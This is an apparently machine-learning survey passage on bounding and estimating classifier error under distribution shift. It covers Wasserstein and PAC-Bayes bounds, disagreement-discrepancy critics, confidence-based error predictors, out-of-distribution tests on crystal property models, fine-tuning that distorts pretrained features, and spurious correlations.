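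Some runs nevertheless diverged, including all three on graphs with a few highly connected hubs. The estimate for those graphs was 24, lower than for two types of graph on which no run diverged. Song and Cai report that, overall, error grew faster where the estimate was larger, but in these results the estimate predicted neither the size of the error nor which runs would diverge.

### Why W1 needs so much data

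W1 is a distance between distributions, but in practice we estimate it from samples, and the estimate can be large even when the distributions are identical. If two samples of 1,000 latents come from the same uniform distribution on a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the true W1 is 0. But to turn one sample into the other, each point must move at least as far as its nearest neighbour in the other sample. That distance averages at least 0.43, so the measured W1 also averages at least 0.43.

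More data reduces the sampling error of W1 slowly. The volume of a ball of radius r in d dimensions is proportional to r^d, so the radius at which a ball contains about one of n points shrinks as n^(−1/d). When d is above 2, the sampling error falls at roughly this rate, like the sampling term for learned priors, so halving the error at d = 10 again takes 1,024 times as much data. With a million latents in each sample, the limit of 0.43 falls only to 0.22. For a latent of 15 numbers, like the one in Zech's pneumonia networks, halving the error takes about 33,000 times as much data.

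On average, the W1 between two samples is higher than the true W1, so using it in the bound tends to be safe but can make a harmless shift look large. The critic network that Shen and colleagues trained errs in the opposite direction, because a critic that has not found the best 1-Lipschitz function gives a value that is too low.

Latents may have many coordinates but low intrinsic dimension, meaning that they lie close to a surface with few dimensions. If both domains lie on a surface of dimension k, the error in estimating W1 from n samples falls roughly as n^(−1/k), so at k = 3 halving the error takes eight times as much data. The bound remains valid because the quantity being estimated is still W1. But if there is noise in all the coordinates, the error falls at the slower rate set by the full number of coordinates once the distances of interest are as small as the noise.

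**Sliced distances.** In one dimension, W1 is easy to compute by sorting the points, and its sampling error typically falls as n^(−1/2). The sliced distance projects the latents onto many random lines and averages the one-dimensional W1 distances. Its sampling error falls at the same rate in any number of dimensions. But projection never lengthens distances, so the sliced distance never exceeds W1 and can't replace it in an upper bound. If every latent moves one unit in the same direction, W1 is 1, while the sliced distance is 0.26 in ten dimensions and 0.025 in 1,024.

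No fixed factor corrects this. For the two samples of 1,000 points from the same cube, the sliced distance is about 0.02, less than a twentieth of their W1. Slicing is enough for a linear head's predictions, which depend only on the projection onto its weight vector, but the correct labels may depend on other directions.

**Entropic distances.** Another method adds a penalty of strength τ to favour transport plans that spread each point's mass over many destinations. This makes the plan much faster to compute. For a fixed τ, the sampling error falls as n^(−1/2), but its constant can grow very quickly as τ shrinks. The transport cost plus the penalty is never below W1, because the plan is still valid and the penalty is never negative, so it still gives an upper bound, apart from sampling error.

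The entropic cost doesn't vanish when the domains are identical. If both domains put half their latents at 0 and half at 2, W1 is 0, but the entropic cost at τ = 1 is 0.57. A popular correction subtracts half of each domain's cost to itself. The corrected value is 0 for identical domains, but it can be lower than W1, so it is no longer a guaranteed upper bound.

### Rescaling the latent space

Even exact values of L and W1 mean little separately, because stretching the latent space by a factor c multiplies W1 by c and divides both L_h and L_f by c, as in the earlier example with latents at 0 and 2.

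A training method that penalises only W1 can appear to succeed just by shrinking the latents. Making them a hundred times smaller also makes W1 a hundred times smaller, but the domains remain as different as before. A penalty on the head's weights alone has the same flaw, since larger latents can compensate for smaller weights. Comparing two models by W1 requires putting W1 on a common scale, for instance by dividing it by the spread of the source latents. Comparing them by the bound requires both L and W1.

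Even when the units are fixed, as with images, a small W1 distance guarantees nothing about error without a limit on L. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When does training on synthetic data provably work?*, prove that a sufficiently flexible classifier can be nearly perfect on generated data and wrong almost everywhere on real data that the generated data do not cover, however small the W1 distance between the two. They constructed such a classifier for 32,200 images that four image generators had produced as counterparts to real photographs. Its error rate was at most 0.5% on the generated images and 99.25% on the real ones. Networks trained in the ordinary way did not behave like this, and their errors on generated and real images were positively correlated. Odunlami and colleagues recover a guarantee by limiting the Lipschitz constants of the classifier and of the true log-odds.

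The product L · W1 stays the same only if all directions are rescaled equally. For example, if the head is h(z) = 0.4z₁ and only z₂ shifts, by one unit, then L_h · W1 is 0.4 even though the shift doesn't change the predictions. Multiplying z₂ by 100 raises W1 to 100 and leaves L_h at 0.4, so the product rises to 40 although the model's predictions are still the same.

Error growth depends on the units as well. Equal rescaling leaves the constant of a transition function unchanged, because it affects input and output alike, but unequal rescaling does not. Consider the transition

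z₁ → 0.5z₁ + 10z₂ and z₂ → 0.5z₂.

The transition z₁ → 0.5z₁ + 10z₂ and z₂ → 0.5z₂ has a Lipschitz constant of about 10, so the recurrence allows the error to grow roughly tenfold at each step. If we measure the second coordinate in units one twentieth as large, so that u = 20z₂, the same transition becomes z₁ → 0.5z₁ + 0.5u and u → 0.5u, and its constant falls to 0.81. The one-step error can be up to 20 times as large in the new units, but with ε = 0.01 in the old ones, the accumulated error never exceeds about 1.05.

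Directions in a learned latent space can differ greatly in how much they contribute to physical error. Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, trained latent world models on simulated pushing tasks and traced their errors to physical quantities. Two latent directions carried about 99.8% of the physical error. A training penalty that treated all latent directions alike reduced the latent differences it targeted, but a version applied to the predictor left 10 to 19% more error in those two directions.

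## Computed bounds compared with measured test error

Researchers have mostly used error bounds to motivate training methods. After surveying 25 published bounds, Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) computed four bounds for trained networks and compared them with the error on the target domain.

### Which bounds are computable

Breitholtz and Johansson rate nine of the 25 bounds as practical to compute for neural networks, including the Wasserstein bounds of Shen, Courty, Redko and their colleagues. But seven of the nine contain λ or another term that requires target labels.

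The other two are the density-ratio bound of Germain and colleagues and a 2012 bound by Zhang and colleagues. Zhang's group measures the shift by the largest difference between the domains in the mean of any function from a chosen class. If the class is the 1-Lipschitz functions, this measure is W1. The 2012 bound's allowance for sample size depends on the complexity of the whole model class, which nobody can compute for a neural network. Germain and colleagues avoid this problem by using PAC-Bayes theory, which Breitholtz and Johansson extended to other bounds.

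### PAC-Bayes bounds

A PAC-Bayes bound covers a distribution over networks instead of a single network. One chooses a prior π over the network's weights without looking at the data that will evaluate the bound. Training then yields a posterior ρ over the weights. This prior has nothing to do with the priors over hidden variables discussed earlier, and ρ need not follow from Bayes' rule. For any fixed γ between 0 and 1 and a sample of m examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

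average error under ρ ≤ (1/γ) · (average sample error under ρ) + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)) / (2γ(1 − γ)m).

If π and ρ are normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ in every direction and centres a distance D apart, then KL(ρ‖π) = D²/(2σ²). The formula depends on how far training moved the weights, but does not include the size of the network.

Suppose m = 50,000, γ = 0.5, δ = 0.05, σ = 0.03 and the sample error is 3%. If training moved the weights a distance of 10, the KL divergence is about 56,000 and the bound is 0.06 + 2.22 = 2.28, which is vacuous. If the distance was 1, the bound is 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08. Increasing σ also reduces the KL divergence, but networks drawn from a wider distribution tend to make more errors.

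A trained network usually ends up far from any prior chosen without data. Breitholtz and Johansson therefore used a data-dependent prior, following a method by Dziugaite and colleagues (2021):

1. Pick a random fraction of the source data, train the network on it for one epoch (a single pass through the data), and centre the prior on the resulting weights.
2. Continue training on all the source data, for up to five epochs, and centre the posterior on the new weights.
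3. Evaluate the bound using only the source data left out of step 1.

The guarantee remains valid because the prior does not depend on the data in step 3. The posterior may depend on those data, and the KL term accounts for this dependence.

### Four bounds on digits and X-rays

The four bounds differ in how they account for the shift and in whether the shift also increases the allowance for sample size. As before, κ is the largest density ratio.

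| Bound | Treatment of the shift | Effect on the sample-size allowance |
|---|---|---|
| additive (Germain's group, 2013) | adds the change in how often two random networks disagree, and the change in how often both are wrong | none |
| multiplicative (Germain and colleagues) | multiplies by κ the rate at which two random networks are both wrong on the source | most of it grows by a factor of κ |
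| importance weighting | multiplies each source loss by its own density ratio | grows by a factor of κ |
| MMD | adds the maximum mean discrepancy between the inputs of the two domains | none |

The importance-weighting bound includes the factor κ because the theorem requires a loss between 0 and 1. Breitholtz and Johansson divide the weighted loss by κ, apply the theorem, and multiply the result by κ. In the example above, κ = 11 would raise the allowance from 0.022 to 0.25. With a weighted error of 0.03, the bound would be 0.31 instead of 0.08.

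Covariate shift and overlap hold by design in both tasks. The digit task mixes plain MNIST digits with MNIST-M digits, which have photographs as backgrounds. In the source, MNIST-M supplies 1/12 of the zeros, 2/12 of the ones, and so on up to 10/12 of the nines. The target consists of the remaining images, so 11/12 of its zeros come from MNIST-M and κ is about 11. The networks had to distinguish the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9.

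For the X-ray task, the source combined the CheXpert collection with a random fifth of the ChestX-ray14 collection. The other four fifths of ChestX-ray14 formed the target, and κ was again about 11. The task was to recognise X-rays with no finding, mostly at 32 × 32 pixels. Breitholtz and Johansson trained a small convolutional network (LeNet-5), a fully connected network and ResNet50.

All four bounds were above 1 on both tasks with ordinary priors, but some fell below 1 with data-dependent priors. The additive bound was the tightest on both tasks, but it uses target labels, which Breitholtz and Johansson supplied for analysis. The importance-weighting bound was nearly as tight without target labels, and it was the tightest bound that one could compute in practice.

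Different terms made the bounds loose:

- The KL term grew as training moved the posterior away from the prior, and it came to dominate as training went on.
- In the multiplicative and importance-weighting bounds, κ magnified this growth. The multiplicative bound was generally looser because it also multiplies every error by the largest ratio, even errors on inputs that are rare in the target.
- The MMD bound started out high because the distance between the input distributions was large, and training the classifier cannot reduce that distance.
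- When the KL term was small, the part of the additive bound that requires target labels could be the largest part.

Because the KL term keeps growing, the bounds reached their minimum at a different point in training from the target error. They therefore could not be used to decide when to stop training. The bounds were consistently lower for architectures that did better on the target, but Breitholtz and Johansson consider three architectures too few to recommend the bounds for choosing a model.

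These conditions were favourable because overlap was guaranteed and the density ratios were known exactly from the way the datasets were mixed. Elsewhere one would have to estimate the ratios, and even a small mistake could change the bound considerably. The MMD was also computed between images, not latents. Computing it between latents might give a smaller distance, but it would add the error from latent concept shift, and estimating that error requires target labels.

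### Disagreement discrepancy

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, proposed a bound that needs neither overlap nor density ratios. For a trained classifier h and any other classifier h′, they define the disagreement discrepancy as

Δ(h, h′) = P_T(h ≠ h′) − P_S(h ≠ h′).

If h′ is the true labelling rule f, a disagreement is an error. The discrepancy is then the difference between the target and source errors, so

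R_T(h) = R_S(h) + Δ(h, f).

This identity is exact, but f is unknown on the target. Rosenfeld and Garg replace it with a classifier that they can train:

1. Train a second classifier, the critic h′, to agree with h on source inputs and disagree with h on target inputs. This makes Δ(h, h′) large and requires no target labels.
2. Assume that Δ(h, f) ≤ Δ(h, h′). In other words, the error of h rises no more under the true labels than it would if the critic were right.
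3. Measure the source error and Δ(h, h′) on held-out samples of n_S source and n_T target inputs, and add an allowance for sampling error.

With probability at least 1 − δ,

R_T(h) ≤ sample R_S(h) + sample Δ(h, h′) + √((n_S + 4n_T) · ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T)).

The factor of 4 arises because each source example contributes the error of h minus h's disagreement with the critic. This difference lies between −1 and 1, a range twice as wide as that of a target example's contribution, and the inequality used to derive the allowance squares the range.

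Suppose h has a source error of 5%, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of the source inputs and 30% of the target inputs. Then Δ(h, h′) is 28%, and the bound before the allowance is 33%. With 10,000 examples from each domain and δ = 0.01, the allowance is 3.4 points, which raises the bound to about 36%. With only 68 target examples, the size of the smallest test sets in the study, the allowance is 19 points.

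The critic must be restricted, because if S and T do not overlap, an arbitrary function can agree with h on every source input and disagree with it on every target input, which makes the bound vacuous. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore used linear critics, which take as input either the trained network's features or its logits, the scores it gives to each class.

Unlike the bound based on the HΔH-divergence, this one has no λ, because the assumption in step 2 takes its place. The twelve interleaved points show what this assumption rules out. Suppose h always predicts 0 and the critic is a threshold. The largest possible Δ(h, h′), and therefore the bound, is 1/6. The bound holds if the target labels are all 0, but if they are all 1, the true error is 1 and the bound fails because no threshold disagrees with h as strongly as the true labels do.

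Rosenfeld and Garg consider such a truth unlikely, since nobody chooses the true labels to defeat a particular classifier. They also cite experiments in which linear classifiers on existing features could perform well under shift. If so, some linear critic should be at least as unfavourable to h as the truth. They call the bound "almost" provable because this part of the argument relies on experience.

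### How often the bound held

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image benchmarks, including satellite photographs and tissue slides from different hospitals. They reported results separately for networks trained with DANN and a related alignment method, CDAN. Each pair of figures in the table shows the share of shifts on which the true error stayed within the bound, then the average gap between the error and the bound. All versions used δ = 0.01 except the last, which omits the sampling allowance.

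| Version of the bound | Other training methods | DANN and CDAN |
|---|---|---|
| critic on features | 100%, 28.1 points | 100%, 19.2 points |
| critic on logits | 98.9%, 15.0 points | 75.0%, 9.4 points |
| critic on logits, no sampling allowance | 75.6%, 8.3 points | 41.7%, 6.4 points |

Using logits leaves the critic with fewer numbers to work with, so it usually finds a smaller discrepancy. The bound becomes tighter but riskier.

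Rosenfeld and Garg had expected the failures on DANN and CDAN. Any critic h′ can serve as a discriminator that predicts "target" when it disagrees with h and "source" when it agrees. If both domains are equally common, this discriminator's accuracy is (1 + Δ(h, h′))/2, so a discrepancy of 0.28 gives an accuracy of 64%. Training that prevents a discriminator from beating chance therefore also prevents any critic from achieving a large discrepancy, even if the target error is high.

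Zhao's counterexample on a line is the extreme case. The two latent distributions are identical, so every critic that uses the latents disagrees with h equally often in both domains, and Δ(h, h′) is 0. For a head with no source error, the bound is 0 plus the sampling allowance, but the target error is 1. The bound can reflect the shift only through differences between the latent distributions, and aligning the domains has removed those differences.

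Once target labels are available, one can sometimes confirm that the assumption held by showing that the measured target error is too far below the bound for sampling error to explain the gap. On shifts with at least 500 test examples, excluding DANN and CDAN, Rosenfeld and Garg could confirm the assumption this way in 55.7% of cases with features and 25.7% with logits, at δ = 10⁻⁶. The remaining cases are undecided. Confirmation on past shifts doesn't guarantee that the assumption will hold on the next one.

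### A flaw in how critics were trained

A critic either agrees or disagrees with h on each input, so small changes in its weights usually leave the discrepancy unchanged and provide no useful gradient for training. Training therefore minimises a smooth surrogate loss. On source inputs, Rosenfeld and Garg used the cross-entropy −log q, where q is the probability that the critic gives to the class chosen by h. On target inputs, they used a loss that grows with the gap between the critic's score for that class and its average score for the others.

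In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025), Marchant, Cullen and colleagues proved that this combination is not Bayes consistent with more than two classes. Minimising the surrogate may fail to maximise the discrepancy, even with unlimited data and an unrestricted critic. They proved the same for a loss that Ginsberg and colleagues had used to detect harmful shifts.

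To maximise the discrepancy, the critic should disagree with h wherever an input is more common under T than under S. With K classes and equal scores for all of them, the source loss pushes the score of h's class up with a force of p_S · (K − 1)/K, and the target loss pushes it down with a force of p_T/2, where p_S and p_T are the densities of the input. The two forces balance when

p_S / p_T = K / (2K − 2).

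The best critic under the surrogate disagrees only below this ratio, which is 0.56 for ten classes. The correct threshold is 1, but the ratio equals 1 only when there are two classes.

Training the critic on the surrogate can make a bound invalid. Suppose there are ten classes and h is wrong only on one group of inputs, which makes up 6% of the source and 9% of the target. Every other input is slightly less common in the target than in the source. The correct critic disagrees with h only on this group, so the discrepancy is 3%. Adding the source error of 6% gives 9%, the true target error. But the group's source-to-target ratio is 0.67, so a critic trained on the surrogate agrees with h there and gives a discrepancy of 0. Apart from the sampling allowance, the bound is then 6%, which is below the true error.

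Marchant and colleagues replaced the target loss with −log(1 − q). The best q at each input is then p_S/(p_S + p_T), which is below one half exactly where T is denser than S. In the example, q is 0.4.

They state that the new surrogate is consistent for any number of classes, but the example suggests that the theorem needs a further condition. The new loss does not depend on how the other nine classes share the remaining probability of 0.6. If one of them receives all of it, the critic disagrees with h, but if they share it equally, each gets 0.067 and the critic agrees because h's class is still the most likely. Counting the critic as disagreeing whenever q is below one half would remove the ambiguity.

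Marchant and colleagues repeated the 2023 experiments on 130 combinations of shift and model, and the new loss gave the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of them. The resulting bounds were higher and therefore more reliable. When δ was small, however, bounds from either loss failed at a rate above δ, whereas Rosenfeld and Garg had reported a failure rate at or below δ.

Marchant and colleagues also altered target images to make the true error exceed the bound by as much as possible. When they altered half of the images, the new loss gave the largest of three estimated discrepancies every time. They point out that the assumption about the critic can still fail under such attacks, and that a better loss does not prevent this.

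The clearest gain was in detecting harmful shifts. On a heart-disease dataset with five levels of severity, a test based on the new loss reached an AUC of 0.908 with ten target patients, compared with 0.821 for the loss of Ginsberg and colleagues. With 50 patients, both AUCs were close to 1.

Mishra and Liu, also in 2025, proposed discounting disagreement where the domains overlap, which makes the bounds less conservative. According to Marchant and colleagues, the surrogate in this proposal is also inconsistent.

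### Estimates without a guarantee

Many methods estimate the target error itself instead of an upper bound on it. They also use unlabelled target inputs, but they have no stated condition under which the estimate must hold.

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its chosen class. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) sets a threshold so that the share of source examples with confidence below it equals the source error. The predicted target error is the share of target examples below the same threshold. For example, if the source error is 10% and 10% of source examples have confidence below 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 25% of target examples fall below 0.7, the predicted target error is 25%. Difference of confidences (DoC) predicts that the target error is the source error plus the drop in average confidence from source to target. Both methods fail if the network is confident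 but wrong on the target.

Confidence optimal transport (COT) computes a Wasserstein distance between the model's predicted class probabilities on the target and the true labels in the source. A variant, COTT, applies a threshold to the transport costs. The dispersion score measures how far apart the predicted classes are in the latent space of the target.

**Agreement.** For many shifts, the target accuracy of different models is close to a linear function of their source accuracy, a pattern called accuracy-on-the-line. Baek and colleagues reported in 2022 that, where this holds, the rates at which pairs of models agree with each other tend to follow the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so one can fit the line to agreement rates and use it to predict accuracy. For example, if pairs of models that agree on 80% of source inputs agree on 60% of target inputs, and pairs that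 agree on 90% of source inputs agree on 75% of target inputs, then a model with 86% source accuracy has a predicted target accuracy of 69%. The published method rescales the percentages before fitting the line. The method needs several models, and it fails if the accuracies don't follow the line.

Rosenfeld and Garg compared their bound with the confidence and transport methods, ATC and COT, on the shifts without DANN or CDAN. ATC was off by 6.7 points on average and COT by 6.9, less than half the 15.0 points for the bound computed from logits. But ATC predicted an error at least as high as the true one on only 30% of shifts, and COT on 26%. When ATC underestimated the error, it did so by 8.4 points on average. The mistakes of these methods grew as the true error rose.

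Even with a safety margin added, the estimates can understate test error by much more than the bound does. Rosenfeld and Garg chose a margin for ATC that covered 95% of shifts on all datasets but one, applied it to the remaining dataset, and repeated this for each dataset. ATC's average gap rose to 15.0 points, the same as the bound's, and it covered 94.4% of shifts. When it missed, it underestimated the error by 8.8 points on average, compared with 0.1 points for the bound's rare misses.

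### Agreement compared with latent distance

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten prediction methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, it measured the rank correlation between a method's scores and the models' true accuracies. A value of 1 means the method ranks the models perfectly, but its predicted accuracies can still be wrong. Earlier studies often compared models of a single architecture and reported correlations above 0.95. *ODP-Bench* mixed architectures, which makes the models harder to rank.

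The table shows six of the methods. CIFAR-10-C contains photographs with artificial distortions such as blur, Camelyon17 contains tissue slides from different hospitals, and CheXpert contains chest X-rays.

| Method | Datasets with correlation above 0.7 | Mean correlation | CIFAR-10-C | Camelyon17 | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 20 | 0.67 | 0.99 | −0.64 | −0.53 |
| ATC | 19 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
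| COTT | 18 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.67 | −0.85 |
| COT | 7 | 0.36 | 0.98 | 0.80 | −0.79 |
| Dispersion | 7 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| DoC | 5 | 0.26 | 0.88 | −0.51 | −0.75 |

Nine of the ten methods had a correlation above 0.7 on CIFAR-10-C, but none did on two collections of wildlife photographs from new camera locations. A method that works on artificial distortions may therefore fail on natural shifts.

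The worst results came from three datasets whose target is a single subgroup that models often misclassify. In CheXpert, for example, the target is women who are ill. Yu and colleagues suggest that models are overconfident on such groups because they have learned a misleading association, such as one between blond hair and women in a collection of portraits.

COT has an additional problem here because it compares target predictions with source labels, which include healthy patients. If a model correctly classifies every woman in the target as ill, its predictions are far from those labels, so COT gives it a bad score. This helps explain the strongly negative correlations and resembles the error that perfect alignment causes when label frequencies differ. Yu and colleagues note that COT and COTT assume only a small change in label frequencies.

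None of the ten methods directly measures the distance between the source and target latents, so the benchmark doesn't show whether that distance predicts error as well as agreement does. The closest substitutes are COT, which works on the model's outputs, and dispersion, which works on target latents alone. Agreement did better than both overall, but both beat it on Camelyon17 and dispersion also beat it on CheXpert. COTT nearly matched agreement, so a transport distance can be informative if it is computed on outputs and the influence of individual transport costs is limited.

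Raw latent distance is also likely to rank models poorly, because each model has its own latent scale. The film-review test by Nikolentzos and Skianis avoids this problem by comparing several targets for one model. Their result suggests that distance can help rank shifts for a fixed model, but not that it can identify which of several models is most accurate on a given target.

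## Observed failures and the terms of the bound they correspond to

Moving R_S to the left-hand side of the Wasserstein bound gives

R_T − R_S ≤ (L_h + L_f) · W1 + E_T|f_S(z) − f_T(z)|.

If the error rises by 30 percentage points, the terms on the right side of the bound must add up to at least 0.30, but we cannot tell from the rise alone which term is large. To attribute a failure to one term, researchers need an experiment that changes that term and leaves the others nearly unchanged, for instance by adding training data in an uncovered region, freezing the encoder, or reversing a misleading cue.

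### Target latents outside the training region

*Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 700 tests of models that predict properties of crystals. In each test, a model is trained without one group of materials, such as all compounds containing magnesium, and then predicts a property of that group, usually formation energy. The score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the group's average.

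Most of these tests were easy. On a database of 146,000 materials, a graph neural network called ALIGNN scored above 0.95 in 85% of cases when one element was missing from the training data. XGBoost, a much simpler ensemble of decision trees, did so in 68%. The worst failures involved hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen.

To find out why, Li and colleagues projected the latents onto a plane and estimated the density of training materials at each test material's position. They counted a test material as outside the training region if that density fell below a threshold.

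| Materials left out of training | Share outside the training region | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| structures with five or more elements | 8% | error below that on ordinary test data |
| magnesium compounds | 24% | R² much lower outside than inside |
| oxygen compounds | 87% | R² above 0.9 inside, near 0 outside |
| hydrogen compounds | 87% | R² of 0.8 inside |

Interpolation is enough to explain large models' success on structures with five or more elements, because 92% of those structures lie inside the training region. Earlier work had presented this success as an emergent ability.

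More training data reduced error only inside the region that the data covered. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to a million structures made the average error on hydrogen compounds five times larger, while the error on ordinary test data kept falling. For fluorine, XGBoost's error fell during the first 20 rounds of training and then rose.

According to the bound, extra data of the same kind may not help because they lower R_S without bringing the training latents closer to the uncovered ones. This does not explain why the error rose, however. With 1% of the data, the errors on hydrogen compounds centred on zero, and with more data they shifted towards overestimates. Li and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the training domain and leave the root cause open.

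Distance explains only part of the error. Density tracked error on average but not for individual materials. A second model, trained to correct the errors on hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, relied mostly on chemical composition, which suggests energy depends on composition differently for these elements. The physical law is the same for all materials, so in the bound this difference belongs to L_f, the steepness of the true rule between the training region and the new compounds. Chlorine is chemically close to fluorine, yet ALIGNN scored above 0.96 on it.

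R² can make such failures look worse than they are. If every prediction is too high by exactly one standard deviation of the true values, R² is 0 even though the ranking is perfect. ALIGNN's predictions had a correlation with the true values of 0.9 for oxygen compounds and 0.7 for hydrogen compounds. A linear correction fitted to some target labels could therefore remove much of the error.

Coverage depends on the encoder as well as the data. ALIGNN and the tree ensembles represent an atom by attributes such as its electronegativity and its group in the periodic table, so the encoding of a new element can be close to those of elements in the training data. A language model given text descriptions of the crystals did well on ordinary test data but worst in most of the missing-element tests. Li and colleagues suggest that it treated each element as an unrelated symbol. With suitable attributes,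 XGBoost scored between 0.87 and 0.93 on whichever metal was missing, even with only 1,200 structures made from six metals.

Adding new kinds of material to the training data should reduce prediction error more than adding more of the same kinds. Datta (2026), in *From Autonomous Knowledge Generation to Generalizable Property Prediction*, assembled a database of crystals whose refractive index changes in an electric field. With 10 materials in the database, a model beat the simple average on 1 of 4 held-out materials, and with 22 it did so on 9 of 13. Datta calls this only a trend because the database snapshots were not a controlled comparison. If the tests were independent, chance would produce a difference at least this large in the same direction about 16% of the time.

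Closeness to the training data does not guarantee success either. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* reports that similarity to the pretraining images has only a limited effect on accuracy for models that also train on several source domains. Earlier studies had linked this similarity with accuracy on new tasks.

### Fine-tuning that distorts the encoder

Many systems start from an encoder that someone else has pretrained on broad data. The user can then train only a new linear head, a method called linear probing, or continue training the whole network, called full fine-tuning. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, proved that full fine-tuning can damage a good encoder. Their theory covers linear networks, which predict v · Bx, where the matrix B is the encoder and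 v is the head:

1. The gradient with respect to B is a combination of training inputs. If a direction u is perpendicular to all of them, Bu never changes.
2. Along directions that the training inputs do cover, the features change for as long as the predictions are wrong.
3. The head adapts to the changed features, so it no longer fits the unchanged ones.

Suppose the pretrained encoder computes z = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and the correct label is z. The new training data vary only in x₁. Linear probing learns a head weight of 1, which predicts the correct label for every input.

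Full fine-tuning starts with a head of 0. With very small steps, the square of the head and the square of the encoder's weight on x₁ grow by the same amount, the first from 0 to 0.5 and the second from 0.5 to 1. The encoder is then x₁ + 0.71x₂ and the head is 0.71, so the prediction is 0.71x₁ + 0.5x₂. This is still correct on the training data, but it is too low by 0.21 for each unit of x₂.

This error can be counted as either encoder error or latent concept shift, so the two are not always separate causes. Compared with the reference encoder x₁ + x₂, which suits the new head, the trained encoder is off by 0.29 at x₂ = 1, so L_h · e is 0.71 × 0.29 = 0.21. If the error is instead counted as concept shift, the label is 0.71z for inputs along x₁ and z for inputs along x₂, which is a shift of 0.21 at the same point.

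The general theorem gives a lower limit on the error, whereas the earlier bounds were upper limits. At every moment of fine-tuning,

√(squared error on T) ≥ √s · [ (c/√k) · min(a, a²/‖w‖) / (1 + ‖w‖)² − ε ].

Here w is the true weight vector, k is the number of features, and ε is the error of the pretrained encoder. The number s is the smallest average squared size of the target inputs along any direction. The number c, between 0 and 1, measures how far the features extend into directions that the training data miss. The number a measures how far the initial head is from the correct one.

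In the example, the lower limit on the error is 0.18 and the actual error is 0.21 when there is a third input coordinate that affects nothing and the target inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1. The limit holds throughout training, so stopping early cannot avoid it. But the limit is 0 if a is 0, which suggests fitting the head by linear probing first and then fine-tuning the whole network.

Kumar and colleagues compared the methods on image classifiers with pretrained encoders. The averages cover six source test sets and ten shifted ones. The table also shows two individual shifts: from sketches to photographs, clip art and paintings (DomainNet), and from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, a close replica.

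| Method | Source average | Shifted average | DomainNet, shifted | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% | 55.5% | 92.3% |
| linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% | 79.7% | 82.7% |
| probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% | 80.7% | 93.5% |

Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. As the theory would suggest, the two exceptions, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, closely replicate the source data. Excluding DomainNet reduces the average advantage of linear probing from 6.9 to 5.0 points.

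The evidence that encoder error caused the loss of accuracy is unusually strong. Fine-tuning changed the features of source images more than those of shifted images. Linear probing before fine-tuning reduced these changes by a factor of 10 to 100 and removed the loss of accuracy. With a weaker pretrained encoder, full fine-tuning could beat linear probing even on shifted data, presumably because the pretrained features were less worth preserving.

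A later comparison, *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025), found the opposite ranking. Linear probing had the lowest OOD robustness, at 61%, and full fine-tuning the highest, at 73%. Models fine-tuned on photographs, the domain closest to the pretraining data, scored 64%, while those fine-tuned on infographics scored 73%. These results show that the theorem's practical advice does not apply to every encoder and task, but they do not refute the theorem itself, which assumes good features and a large shift. *FACT* (2026), a method for choosing which examples to fine-tune on, relies on the same analysis and acknowledges that the linear case is a simplification.

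### A spurious feature that reverses

Training favours a spurious feature when it predicts the source labels better than the real cause does. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, describe a standard test case with a cause a, a label y and a by-product b:

a = noise of size s,  y = a + noise of size s,  b = y + noise of size 1,

where size means standard deviation and s varies between domains. If s is 3 in the source, the best linear predictor is 0.1a + 0.9b. Its squared error is 0.90, compared with 9 for predicting y from a alone. If s is 0.5 in the target, the same predictor has an error of 0.81, while a alone gives 0.25. The rule from cause to label never changed, but the distribution of y given a and b did, so an encoder that keeps both has latent concept shift.

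In this example the spurious feature becomes less informative. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) examines text classifiers when a spurious feature's correlation with the label reverses. An actor cue correlated with the label during training. The test sets included clean text, text with the same correlation, and text with the correlation reversed. The table compares ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which penalises a representation that needs a different head in each training environment. The last row is the simple average of the other rows.

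| Test text | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| clean | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| cue agrees with the label | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| cue contradicts the label | 57.4% | 67.1% |
| average | 73.4% | 70.4% |

The ordinary classifier scored 29.6 points lower when the cue was reversed. The conditions differ in how the cue relates to the label, so latent concept shift is the natural explanation. IRM cut the difference to 5.5 points but scored 4.3 points lower on clean text. Ordinary training still has the better average, because its gains where the cue agrees with the label make up for its losses where the cue is misleading.

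The same effect appears with coloured digits in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022), where several methods had high accuracy on domains where colour predicted the label and poor accuracy on one where the relation was reversed. The accuracy gap between the worst and the typical domain remained large after adding another domain with the usual relation, but narrowed considerably after adding one with the reversed relation.

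In photographs, the misleading cue is often the background. Nilesh Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, reports 57.3% accuracy for the worst-performing group on Waterbirds, a dataset in which the type of bird usually matches the background. He slightly perturbs each training image and checks whether the prediction flips, which happens far more often for images that break the correlation. Rebalancing the training data with the images detected this way raised the worst group's accuracy to 80.8%, and using the true group labels raised it to 85.8%. The gain suggests that the correlation caused most of the failure.

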